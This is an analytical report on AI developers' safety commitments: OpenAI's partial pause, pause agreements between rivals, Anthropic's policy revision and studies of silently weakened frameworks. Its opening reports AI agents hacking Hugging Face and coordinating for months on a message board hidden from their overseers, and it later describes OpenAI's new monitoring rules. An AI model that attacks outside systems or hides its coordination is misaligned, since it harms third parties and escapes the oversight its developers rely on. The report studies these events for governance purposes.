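In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI (models that carry out tasks on their own using software tools) hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Fortune (2026), the agents had been working together for months and leaving each other notes on a message board that OpenAI's employees didn't know about. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that Astra, a model it was developing, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks in OpenAI's framework.

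On 18 August, OpenAI explained its response in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had held back several kinds of work, including some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for doing tasks well.

| What OpenAI held back | For how long |
|---|---|
| Running frontier models in its research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access | It restored a limited, safer way to run code "fairly quickly" and reviewed the rest case by case |
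| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August |
| Astra training and tests that didn't meet new security rules | Until it had moved them to more secure systems, with many still waiting on 18 August |

The restart date comes from a later OpenAI post, *Path to Astra*. Axios suggested in *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) that the delay might be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

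The pause was partial. OpenAI stated that it was not pausing all research, training or products, and its researchers seem to have stayed busy. Fortune (2026) reports that in mid-August, while the largest training run was on hold, experiments per researcher reached the highest level OpenAI had recorded. The company released Astra on 3 September, sixteen days after explaining the pause. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI built the model with its largest training run so far, using more than 100,000 specialised chips.

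The lasting burden may matter more than the two-week pause. Before the hack, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and did not monitor every run in which models used tools. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and tests with tools on its more capable models, and estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors. If the system raises a top-priority alert and staff can't show within 30 minutes that it is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. A rival without such a system still avoids the extra computing after the pause has ended.

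Outsiders couldn't easily judge how much the pause had improved safety. Fortune noted in August that OpenAI had not yet published a full technical account of the hack, so it was hard to tell whether the new protections were adequate.

It is also hard to find any effect of OpenAI's two-week pause on the race. The programmer Simon Willison quotes a comparison by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which gave Astra 61 points on its general index at release. That was five points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and also behind Meta's newly released Muse Spark 1.3, although Astra did very well on cybersecurity tests. The two lost weeks can't explain Astra's lower score, because such models take months to develop and Astra scored the same as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model.

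OpenAI's pause also doesn't show that one company's restraint leads others to follow. In its August statement, OpenAI gave its own security failures and its model's abilities as reasons, and didn't make the pause conditional on anyone else's behaviour. Anthropic's six-week postponement came about three months later, and Amodei justified it by the need to strengthen Anthropic's own safeguards. OpenAI's example may have made that decision easier, but the timing alone is poor evidence that it did. Anthropic planned to start the postponed training in January, so nobody could tell by December whether waiting had made it fall behind its competitors.

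A two-week pause was also a weak test of the displacement argument. The leading companies are typically a few months apart, so two weeks would barely raise a worse rival's chance of leading, which is the figure the earlier break-even calculation depends on. A six-month pause would show much more about how rivals respond, but it would also endanger a company's position much more if Karnofsky is right about those rivals.

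### Whether safety policies make companies pause

In February 2026, Karnofsky predicted that no company would pause significantly because of a safety policy of the kind Anthropic was then rewriting. OpenAI's decision to pause in August is a useful test of that prediction, because the company had such a policy.

The policy had some influence. When OpenAI decided that Astra might be at the Critical level, it applied its strictest security rules to work on the model, which delayed much of that work. But the company stopped running models in parts of its research systems immediately after the hack, before it reached any conclusion about Astra. It also described its new measures as going beyond its existing framework. A developer that had just discovered its agents attacking another company might well have stopped some of its training even without a written policy.

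Whether the pause was significant is a matter of judgement. OpenAI reported great cost and delays to its research, though it gave no figure for the cost, but it paused the main training for two weeks and released the model soon afterwards. The August pause therefore doesn't clearly refute Karnofsky's prediction, but it does make one reading of it look too gloomy. Companies will sometimes stop when their own systems frighten them, even if a written threshold wouldn't have been enough to make them stop.

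Anthropic's later delay also fits that reading. It lasted six weeks, compared with OpenAI's two, and came after Anthropic gave up its pledge on absolute risk. Defenders of the new policy can argue that the company didn't need the old pledge to hold back. Critics can reply that Anthropic chose the length itself, and that a strict pledge matters most when the necessary delay is longer than a company would volunteer.

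### Making restraint joint

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* and the legislation he proposed in November, Amodei tried to get developers to hold back together. The models partly support his approach. A law that punished careless companies would reduce the advantage of being the only careless one, and it would also bind companies that refuse to sign voluntary agreements.

A law or treaty needs information about what developers are doing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) argues that the public should know how the most capable systems are developing inside the laboratories and how they drive research there. Such openness would help inspectors notice a company secretly speeding up. But it would also show competitors how close the others were, and in *Racing to the Precipice* that kind of knowledge made teams take more risks. Reporting confidentially to a regulator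 would avoid some of that danger.

Gan's model shows why an agreement between rivals may also weaken with time. If two countries stop improving their AI but keep building data centres, one that later cheats can use the new computing power to advance quickly, leaving the other less time to notice and respond. In his main example, the country that is behind would need twelve months to catch up at the start of a pause but less than six after two years. The countries must therefore spend more and more on monitoring to deter cheating, until monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to them.

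| Terms of the agreement | How long cooperation can last |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 months |
| Both countries also do matched safety research that each can verify | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cooperation fails from the start |

Gan chose these numbers to illustrate the mechanism, and they describe countries, not companies. When companies are under one government, a court can order an inspection or impose a fine, so neither side has to threaten to resume the race. But companies tend to be closer together in the race than Gan's two countries, which in his model leaves less time to respond and makes deterrence more expensive. He applies the result to a plan by the AI Futures Project for the United States and China to pause from 2035 to 2040. Five years is nearly twice as long as the longest period in the table, so the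 two countries would need much cheaper monitoring, a limit on new computing power or some other change to keep the agreement worth honouring until the end.

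## What is owed when a commitment is revised

A developer that publishes a safety framework can usually change it without anyone else's consent, unlike countries that have agreed with each other to slow down. The developer replaces the document with a new version, and from then on people judge the company by that version. Whether this wrongs anyone depends on what kind of statement the old version was.

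### Aims, predictions, plans and promises

Suppose a company writes that by the end of next year its security will stop a foreign government's hackers. This could be an aim, a prediction, a plan, or a promise that other people may rely on and hold the company to. If the security isn't ready in time, a company with an aim has fallen short, one that made a prediction was wrong, and one with a plan may have changed its mind. Only a company that made a promise has let somebody down just by not doing what it said.

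The word "commitment" blurs these differences. A runner can be committed to training every morning without owing it to anyone. Anthropic's 2025 policy called itself a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, which most readers would take for a promise, but the company also kept the right to revise it. The safety goals that Anthropic has published since February 2026 are more clearly aims, because the company calls them "nonbinding but publicly-declared". Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* asks the company to stop using the word "committed" for things it could drop, and to write instead that it intends to do them.

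It also matters who receives a promise, because normally only that person can cancel it. Customers often have contracts that state what happens if the company doesn't perform. Governments have received pledges too, and could release a company from them. Employees who took a job because of a safety pledge gave their work partly in return for it. The public has the most to lose from a dangerous model, but it gave nothing in return for the pledge and mostly never heard of it. Nobody can easily release a company on the public's behalf. Anthropic's board approved the new policy on behalf of the company that made the commitment, which is different from consent by the people who received it.

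### Why promises bind

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon argues that promises bind because of the expectations they create. Roughly, if you deliberately lead someone to expect that you will do something, knowing they want to be sure of it, and you both understand this, you must do it unless they release you or you have a special justification.

Scanlon also describes weaker duties that apply even without a promise. We should take care not to give people false expectations that could cause them serious losses. If we have given them such expectations, we should take reasonable steps to prevent the loss, and a timely warning may be enough. A warning isn't enough if we made a promise, because the other person wanted the thing done.

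On this account, it matters what people believed. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned about AI for decades, as saying he never had the slightest confidence in Anthropic's policy. Yudkowsky would therefore have little complaint of his own if the company abandoned it, but an engineer who turned down another job because of the policy would have a strong one. Oddly, this implies that a company's promises bind it less when people trust it less, so a notorious liar could make almost any promise without being bound by it.

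Other philosophers, including H. L. A. Hart and more recently Seana Shiffrin and David Owens, hold that a promise gives another person a right. If you promise to drive me to the airport, the decision about whether you go passes from you to me, even if I privately doubt that you will turn up. On this view, a company that breaks a promise can wrong people who never believed it would keep it.

It is hard to say who has a right to see the commitment kept. Someone usually has to accept a promise for it to count as one. A job applicant who asks whether the company would really pause, hears that it would, and takes the job has clearly accepted a promise. A statement on a website, addressed to nobody in particular, is more like a vow. But if norms about dangerous models are constraints, as argued earlier, members of the public had a claim not to be endangered before any company made a promise. A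 company that withdraws its promise therefore still has whatever duty it had before making it.

### Changed circumstances and exit clauses

Neither account makes promises unbreakable. Scanlon allows people to break a promise when they have a special justification, and defenders of rights accept that something more important can outweigh a right. Whoever overrides the right may still owe its holder an explanation or compensation, as the stranded backpacker may owe the owner of the cabin whose furniture he burned.

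A change of circumstances better justifies revising a commitment if nobody could have foreseen it. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, for example, lets a state withdraw because of a fundamental change only if the parties hadn't foreseen it. Competition between AI companies was easy to foresee in 2023, when METR was already suggesting an escape clause for it. The political climate was harder to predict. Anthropic had hoped that by the time its models became very dangerous, governments would see the danger and help put safeguards in place. It reports that government action has instead been slow and that politicians have come to put competitiveness first.

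An exit clause works differently, because it limits what the company promised. In 2023, the White House obtained voluntary commitments from leading AI companies that were to last until regulations covering the same issues came into force. A company that stopped following them at that point would break no promise. But a company can use an exit clause only on the terms it stated. GovAI describes how Anthropic changed the exit clause in its policy. The 2023 version mentioned an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 version covered any developer that had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards, but it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to act.

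A general right to revise is harder to interpret. If it lets a company delete any commitment whenever it likes, the company hasn't promised anything. Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* that a ruler who can release himself whenever he wants, and so "is bound to himself only", is "not bound". A more natural reading is that the company may correct mistakes and update details in good faith. An employer that can amend its staff handbook may change the procedure for claiming expenses, but nobody would think this allowed it to stop paying wages.

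### The dispute over Anthropic's revision

Karnofsky thinks people should judge the February 2026 policy on its merits. He points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, and says a voluntary pause was never one of the main goals. He wanted the policies to push companies to build safeguards, test practices that governments could later require, and create more agreement about the risks. He expected the first attempt at a new kind of policy to need fundamental changes, and he thinks the old targets were doing harm. He didn't find them easy to change, and began pushing for a new version a year before it came out. He wants revisions to take some effort, but he doesn't want readers to assume that loosening a commitment is bad in itself.

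Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on, and so made it harder for anyone to trust it, or for companies and governments to trust each other. He doesn't want Anthropic to pause merely because it once said it would, and he thanks the company for announcing the change before it had to. But he thinks someone who is right to break a promise must still answer for having made it. He quotes Oliver Habryka, another critic, who thinks that the old policy was unworkable, that Anthropic was right to abandon it, and that people should still hold the company accountable.

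The two sides therefore disagree less about what Anthropic should do now than about what it had told people before. Mowshowitz collects the following evidence:

- Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, told a critic that the conditions for a pause were very clear, and quoted the first policy's commitment to pause if safety work fell behind. He now says he was describing where the policy drew its lines, without claiming that the lines would never move.
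- Habryka says employees told him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy tied the company to the mast, like Ulysses sailing past the Sirens. He recalls some saying they were ready to pause if they couldn't protect their models from state-backed hackers.
- Ruben Bloom says employees told him in 2022 that Anthropic wouldn't push forward the frontier of AI capabilities. When the company later did so, the safety policy became the new reason not to worry.
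- Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who prefers the new policy, accepts that the company and many of its staff made the commitments sound much more ironclad in 2023 and 2024 than they turned out to be. He calls this poor judgement and includes himself in the criticism.

Habryka and Bloom are recalling private conversations, and both are critical of the company. Thomas's statement is stronger evidence because it goes against his employer's interest. He also agrees that the safety policy helped attract staff, though he thinks talk of not pushing the frontier mattered more. He denies that the policy was meant to head off regulation, and declines to discuss whether it helped raise money.

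There is much less evidence about what anyone lost. Karnofsky says he has seen surprisingly few specific examples of people who made important plans because of the policy. People may be reluctant to describe their career decisions in public, but anyone who claims that many of them relied on a promise should eventually provide some names or numbers.

| Point in dispute | Fact or ethics | Where it stands |
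|---|---|---|
| What the old policy contained | Fact | Commitments to pause, an exit clause and a right to revise |
| What staff told outsiders | Fact | Several people report strong assurances, and an employee broadly agrees |
| How many people relied on this, and at what cost | Fact | Little public evidence |
| Whether keeping the pledge would have made the public safer | Mostly fact | Depends largely on who would have taken the lead |
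| Whether a right to revise covers dropping the central pledge | Ethics, once the wording is known | Doubtful if the company encouraged people to count on the pledge |
| Whether the change wrongs people who never believed the pledge | Ethics | Possibly on the rights accounts, but hardly on Scanlon's |
| Whether loosening a commitment is a mark against a company in itself | Ethics | Yes, if it was a promise, though there may be a justification |

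The exit clause doesn't settle the matter in Anthropic's favour, because the company used its general right to revise instead. The clause depended on what a careless rival had done or was about to do, and Anthropic itself says that the situation it fears hasn't yet arisen. Mowshowitz adds that under the old clause Anthropic would have followed a careless rival across the threshold, at little extra risk to the world, whereas now it might cross first. GovAI similarly says that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and lower them if others fell short, but now starts from weaker ones and raises them if others raise theirs or if it has a clear lead.

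Scanlon's weaker duties make it possible to criticise Anthropic without first deciding whether it made a promise. GovAI, which is fairly sympathetic to the new policy, concludes that the company gave the impression that its pledge was binding and failed to correct that impression. Thomas says many staff could read early discussion of something like the new approach in January 2025. Later that year, Anthropic published a version of its policy that still contained the public commitment. A company can't announce every idea its staff discuss, and the board approved the change only shortly before it was published. But people deciding in 2025 whether to join the company would have benefited from a warning that the central pledge was under review.

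The case that Anthropic broke a promise is strong for people whom its employees had personally assured. It is weaker for the general public, since the text included a right to revise and few people had accepted a promise. In both cases, Anthropic may have been justified if it was right that keeping the pledge would have made the world less safe. It has explained its reasons at length, and it didn't weaken any safeguard already in place. It could also let employees who joined because of the pledge leave without financial loss, which would cost a company of its size little.

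### Changes that nobody announced

People can judge a revision only if they know what changed. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how often developers tell them. Zhu collected every public version he could find of twelve developers' safety frameworks, along with any explanations they published for their revisions. He compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions, commitment by commitment. A change counted as material if it altered, for example, what a commitment covered, what triggered it, how strongly it bound the company or what followed from a test result.

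Zhu called a material change announced if someone who read only the company's explanation would learn what had changed and in which direction, partially announced if the explanation mentioned only the general topic, and silent if the explanation didn't mention it at all. Across the eight revisions that came with an explanation, he counted 392 material changes, of which 140 were announced, 134 partially announced and 118 silent.

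| Revision | Announced | Partially announced | Silent | Changed commitments that became weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1.0 to 2.0 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 47 of 57 |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 56 of 60 |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 30 of 32 |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 17 of 23 |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 6 of 16 |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 11 of 24 |
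| Microsoft, 1 to 2026 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 9 of 13 |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 11 of 15 |

The last column leaves out new commitments and counts a commitment as weaker if the company removed it or moved it out of the framework. xAI made the other four revisions and published no explanation for any of them. It weakened 43 of the 66 existing commitments it changed. Across all twelve revisions, companies weakened 230 of the 306 existing commitments they changed, or 75%, and added 173 new ones.

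Some of the examples are small, as when Microsoft began reviewing its framework every twelve months instead of six and described this as "adjusting" the schedule. OpenAI made a more serious change when it dropped a commitment to keep enabling outside researchers and governments to test its models. It kept only an optional clause about outside evaluation, and did not mention this in its list of twelve changes. Meta also seriously weakened its policy, changing its response to a high-risk model from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", but it stated the change openly, so readers could object to it.

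Zhu's comparison also complicates the argument about Anthropic, because in October 2024 the company had already removed the sentence Hubinger quoted, which committed it to pause if its safety work fell behind. The new text called for prompt action to reduce the risk in the meantime, and Zhu found no mention of the change in Anthropic's explanation. A narrower promise to pause some training remained until February 2026, when Anthropic announced its removal. People who felt betrayed in 2026 had therefore lost part of the pledge sixteen months earlier, and many may not have noticed.

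The finding that companies hide weakenings more than strengthenings is less secure. Companies failed to fully announce 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings, but if only completely silent changes count, the figures are nearly the same, at 33% and 30%. Companies seem to mention both kinds but to be vaguer about the weakenings. Zhu doesn't claim they do this on purpose, and the staff who write these explanations may be keener to describe what they have added.

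The counts depend on difficult judgements. Zhu used Anthropic's Claude models for the first round of coding and for the checks on it, and no other person coded the changes independently. The models often disagreed about whether a change was announced or only partially announced. An earlier round of coding classed 53% of changes as completely silent and the final round classed only 30% that way, although the share that companies didn't fully announce stayed almost the same. The method also counts a minor schedule change the same as the loss of a right to halt development. A weaker text doesn't show that a company's safeguards have become weaker in practice.

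Even so, the results show a problem with measuring partial compliance. Suppose a framework contains twenty commitments, and the company drops three each year and keeps the rest. It can truthfully report full compliance every year, but after four years it will be keeping only eight of the original twenty. Outsiders need to compare its conduct with earlier versions of the framework as well as the current one.

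California requires large developers to publish a justification within thirty days of materially changing their safety frameworks, but a good reason for a revision doesn't show readers what changed. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change and whether it strengthens or weakens the framework. A marked-up copy showing every edit provides most of this information. Anthropic has published marked-up copies for five of its revisions, but not for the largest.

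### Promises to the White House

A company can also break a promise without revising it. The White House commitments of 2023 can be used to check for this because sixteen companies eventually signed the same list. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company separately, agreed on about three-quarters of the answers and settled the rest with their colleagues.

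| Company | Share of the 30 points |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% |
| IBM | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% |
| Apple | 13% |

The average score was about 52%. Scores for individual commitments varied even more. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated sound and images, partly because those that don't make sound or image models got the points automatically. The eight that do averaged 84%. Companies averaged 34% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws and 17% on protecting model weights, where eleven scored zero. All sixteen had described what their models could do, which also helps to market them, but only Anthropic had disclosed a programme for detecting threats from its own staff.

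A score of zero means Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence, but the company may still have kept its promise. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies hadn't agreed to publish proof, and they have good reasons to keep some security measures secret. The scores can also be too generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The scores also can't show whether the pledge changed anything, since a company may have been doing the same things before it signed.

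The study does show that the public could learn very little from a company's signature alone. OpenAI and Apple made the same commitments, but by the end of 2024 OpenAI had published evidence for 25 of the 30 points and Apple for only four. Apple had less time than the rest because it signed only in July 2024, but that can't explain why companies that signed in September 2023 were still at 37%.

### An older record from the chemical industry

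It is rarely possible to measure whether an AI company's promise made anyone safer. Promises are easier to test in the chemical industry because American factories must report how much of each toxic substance they release. In 1984, a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and badly damaged the industry's reputation. The industry's main American trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a set of principles and codes of practice that all members had to adopt. In the period studied, the programme had no real penalties for members that ignored the codes.

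Andrew King and Michael Lenox examined the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using the factories' reports from 1987 to 1996 and giving more weight to more toxic substances. They compared each factory's pollution with their estimate of what a factory of its size and type would normally release, so they could track members and non-members of the programme without penalising companies for being large.

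Members polluted more than other firms in the same lines of business, and they improved more slowly than non-members after the programme began. King and Lenox found no evidence that joining made companies clean up faster. They concluded that an industry can hardly regulate itself without explicit sanctions, because companies can benefit from a programme's reputation without cleaning up.

This shows that signing up to a standard can be a poor guide to conduct, even when the standard is sensible and outsiders can measure the harm. It doesn't prove that Responsible Care made its members worse. Companies didn't join at random, and the heaviest polluters may have had both the greatest need for a better image and the hardest problems to fix. The factories also reported their own emissions. AI developers have no equivalent of those reports, so a safety pledge that changed nothing would be harder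 to detect.

### Whether competition can raise standards

Anthropic is optimistic mainly because competition can also push companies toward stronger safety practices. It hoped its first policy would start the "race to the top" that Amodei describes. Eleven other companies have since adopted safety frameworks, so the idea spread.

Safety frameworks spread slowly, though, and competition wasn't the only cause. Google DeepMind's first framework came out eight months after Anthropic's, and Meta's came out seventeen months after. Meta's also came after the pledges at the Seoul summit, so governments deserve some of the credit. Zhu's figures also show that most of the changes companies made to existing commitments after publishing frameworks weakened them. Clauses that let a company take account of careless rivals appeared in OpenAI's framework in 2025 and then more prominently in Anthropic's in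 2026. Companies can learn from each other how to weaken commitments as well as how to make them, though this sequence doesn't prove that Anthropic copied OpenAI.

Karnofsky used to think companies might compete over the wording of their policies. He now expects that some companies with dedicated staff will do good things in the spirit of their policies, and that others will then match whatever is visible. Wang and colleagues' results fit this. Companies did best on things customers and journalists can see, such as reports on what a model can do, and worst on things that happen out of sight, such as guarding model weights. If Karnofsky is right, the public can reasonably expect competition to improve published reports and misuse filters, which users test every day, but has little reason to expect it to improve internal security.

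Anthropic now promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they work better and cost about the same. GovAI welcomes this as support for a race to the top. However, the promise covers only improvements that don't put Anthropic at a disadvantage, and competition does the most harm when safeguards are expensive. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, has said that if all its competitors are openly doing the right thing about catastrophic risk, Anthropic will do as well or better. Mowshowitz replies that being as responsible as the least responsible major rival is no comfort, though he expects Anthropic to do much better than that.

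A company can rebuild trust by keeping its new, weaker commitments. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that it had met two of its published safety goals by launching a set of ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report on how changes to its data-retention policies could improve its safeguards. These are real steps, but starting a project and writing a report are among the easiest goals to meet. Mowshowitz has said he will publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period at significant sacrifice to itself. It is unclear whether the six-week postponement Anthropic announced in November is long enough to count, but such a delay is better evidence than a finished report because the company gave something up.

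In his newsletter *Clear-Eyed AI* in April 2025, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, gave the main objection to relying on a race to the top. He argued that making frontier AI safe enough also requires minimum practices for every developer, which he called lifting up the floor. A good example can attract companies that want to look responsible, but it can't compel the others. In June 2026, xAI changed its own framework without publishing an explanation, even though Anthropic's marked-up revisions had been available to it for about a year.

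## How strict a commitment should be

A developer can keep every promise by promising very little. If it promises a lot, it may do more for safety, but it may also break or rewrite its promises. However, "strict" can mean that a commitment demands a lot, is worded precisely, or is hard to escape.

A company might promise to do six weeks of security work before every large training run unless its chief executive decides otherwise. This promise is precise and fairly demanding, but very easy to escape. A contract never to release an unsafe model is demanding and hard to escape, but the parties could argue for years about what counts as unsafe. A legal duty to publish a report every June is precise and hard to escape, but demands very little.

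Anthropic's old pledge to keep absolute risk acceptable demanded a lot, but it was less strict in other ways. The policy included an exit clause and allowed Anthropic to revise it, and GovAI notes that the company never clearly defined the safeguards it would need for much more capable models. So people who agreed that the pledge wasn't working could still disagree about whether Anthropic should have demanded less of itself, said more clearly what it would do, or made the pledge harder to change.

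### How much to demand

A simple invented model shows why the answer depends on what happens when a company misses its target. Let s be the amount of protection the company promises, from 0 for none to 1 for complete protection. Harder targets are easier to miss, so let the chance of meeting the target be 1 − s. If the company meets it, the public gets protection s. If the company misses, some of its work may still be useful, and the public gets a fraction k of s. The expected protection is

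(1 − s) × s + s × k × s = s − (1 − k)s²

This is highest when s = 1 / (2(1 − k)), or when s = 1 if the formula gives a larger number.

| Fraction of the protection that survives a miss (k) | Best target (s) | Chance of meeting it | Expected protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.63 | 38% | 0.31 |
| 0.4 | 0.83 | 17% | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 0.50 |

The more protection a company keeps when it misses its target, the stricter the target should be. Once a miss preserves half the protection aimed for, the company does best to aim for complete protection (1.0). It is certain to fail, but it still gets 0.5. If it aimed for 0.5 instead, it would succeed half the time, but the expected protection would be only about 0.38.

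In the earlier example, a thief had three ways to steal a model. Closing two of them brought two-thirds of the full benefit if the thief picked one at random, but no benefit if the thief found the open one. A company that mainly fears careless thieves should therefore try to close every route, even if it will probably miss one. A company that fears well-informed thieves may do better with a smaller job it can finish, such as fully protecting one model instead of partly protecting three.

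Companies rarely know k, the value of a miss. If k is equally likely to be 0 or 0.5, the best target is about 0.67, the same as if k were known to be the average, 0.25. A company that aimed for complete protection, hoping its misses would be useful, would achieve nothing if they turned out to be worthless.

The model leaves out what the company spends on trying to meet the target, the chance that a careless rival takes the lead in the meantime, and the possibility that the company hides a miss or drops the target after one. It also leaves out morale, and people may give up on a target that looks hopeless. To allow for that, suppose that k falls as the target gets harder, so that k = 0.8 × (1 − s). A miss then preserves almost 80% of the protection if the target is very easy and nothing if it is as hard as possible. The best target drops to about 0.57, where a miss still preserves about 35%.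 A company that assumed a miss would preserve 35% whatever the target would wrongly aim for more than 0.75. So a company can't justify a harder target just because near misses of its present one are useful.

### Penalties for missing

Regulators face a similar problem when they can't make every firm comply. In *Standard setting with incomplete enforcement revisited*, Jones (1989) reports that W. Kip Viscusi and Richard Zeckhauser's 1979 analysis assumed that a firm pays the same penalty for any violation. She says they concluded that an agency with too few resources to enforce a standard should, in most circumstances, set a less strict one than it would if it could secure full compliance. Jones showed that this advice depends on how the penalty varies with the violation. She thought that the penalties and inspections under environmental laws of the time favoured stricter standards to compensate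 for weak enforcement.

An invented example shows how both can be right. Suppose a company cares only about money, and its first week of security work costs $1 million, the second $2 million, the third $3 million, and so on. The table gives the number of weeks of security work it would do.

| Penalty | If the standard is four weeks | If the standard is six weeks |
|---|---|---|
| $12 million for any shortfall | 4 | 0 |
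| $3.5 million for each missing week | 3 | 3 |
| $1 million for the first missing week, $2 million for the second, and so on | 2 | 3 |

With a flat penalty, meeting a four-week standard costs $10 million, which is less than the fine. Meeting a six-week standard costs $21 million, so the company pays the fine and does no work, because partial work wouldn't reduce the fine. If the fine is the same for each missing week, the company does every week of work that costs less than the fine for missing it, and the stricter standard makes no difference. The stricter standard gets more work out of a company that can't afford to meet it only when larger shortfalls bring disproportionately larger penalties.

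A company that misses its own voluntary commitment usually faces embarrassment instead of a fine, so how strict its commitments can usefully be depends partly on how critics respond. If journalists write the same story about a company that finishes its safeguards a week late and one that never starts them, the penalty is flat, and demanding targets will tend to backfire. If they report the size of the shortfall, companies have a reason to come close to the target.

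Strict commitments also use up resources. *Legal Standards, Enforcement and Corruption* (Immordino and Pagano, 2003) points out that stricter laws need more thorough and more expensive enforcement, so the best legal standard depends on a government's tax revenue and the honesty of its officials. Few outsiders can currently check an AI company's security, and they may be unable to verify a very demanding commitment. *Does Overregulation Cause Underregulation?* (Mendeloff) argues that excessively strict regulation of some hazards was one reason American regulation of toxic substances was too weak overall. A company that puts most of its security staff on one ambitious goal could similarly neglect its ordinary defences.

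### Anthropic's experience with its own targets

Karnofsky thinks something like this happened at Anthropic. He gives the most detailed public account of how strict targets worked inside an AI company, but he is an employee defending a policy whose development he led, and outsiders cannot check most of what he reports.

The old policy set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that became stronger as models became more dangerous. ASL-3 was for models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. It required Anthropic to make its models resistant to jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. Karnofsky believes the company wouldn't have become as good at this without something very like the policy.

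Karnofsky attributes this partly to researchers giving priority to building better filters, but he puts more weight on coordination. Engineers had to fit the filters into the company's products and keep them fast and cheap. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and decide which customers deserved an exemption. Partners that offered the models on their own platforms had to run the same filters. Many of these people were busy and had their own views about what was dangerous, and a public goal backed by the company's leaders gave them a reason to cooperate. Karnofsky isn't sure the result was worth the effort, but he considers it proof that a policy can get a company to do something difficult.

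Karnofsky calls the effect on security mixed. The company built up its security team and limited how quickly data could leave its systems, which makes it harder to copy a model's weights. But staff disagreed about what ASL-3 required. Some thought it required preventing theft even by technically skilled employees with permission to use the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others assumed a lower standard, which he thinks the company probably met even without the new limits. He also worries that the company underinvested in dull, general improvements that would have helped against many threats.

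Anthropic eventually settled the disagreement by choosing the lower bar. In May 2025, the month it put ASL-3 into effect, the company excluded all sophisticated insiders from the people its security had to stop, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The previous version of the policy had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic said the danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than a theft. That may well be right, but a company that leaves a target vague until the deadline will decide what it promised when the easier answer is most convenient.

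The ASL-4 goals were much harder. People generally took them to mean that Anthropic would have to protect its weights from state-backed hackers, and its leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of models that dangerous within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do it in that time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so much that the effect would be similar. The urgency of the ASL-3 work disappeared. Staff could either try long shots that would probably waste their time, or make gradual improvements and hope that the requirement wouldn't apply soon.

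He concludes that the best targets are ambitious but achievable. His example is a runner who gets a better time over five kilometres by trying to beat her own record than by trying to beat the world record. This conclusion comes from the version of the model in which a miss is worth less as the target gets harder. When Anthropic wrote its new safety goals, it asked the people who would have to do the work whether they thought it was possible.

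ASL-3 and ASL-4 differed in more than difficulty, though. The ASL-3 deadline was close and the goal for filters was fairly clear, whereas the ASL-4 goals were distant and poorly defined. Staff may have lost their urgency because they didn't know what to build. If so, Anthropic could have kept its ambitious goals and divided them into definite steps. It has done this to some extent, since its plans now include research projects on protecting models from the best-resourced attackers, but it no longer promises to hold a model back until those projects succeed.

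### The price of pulling the trigger

Karnofsky's second complaint about the old policy is more worrying, because it concerns honesty. The policy would have required Anthropic to pause or slow down on its own if it declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. He thought this could do extreme damage to the company for little public benefit, and he felt enormous pressure to conclude that its models lacked the dangerous abilities or that its safeguards were on track. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable decisions because of this pressure.

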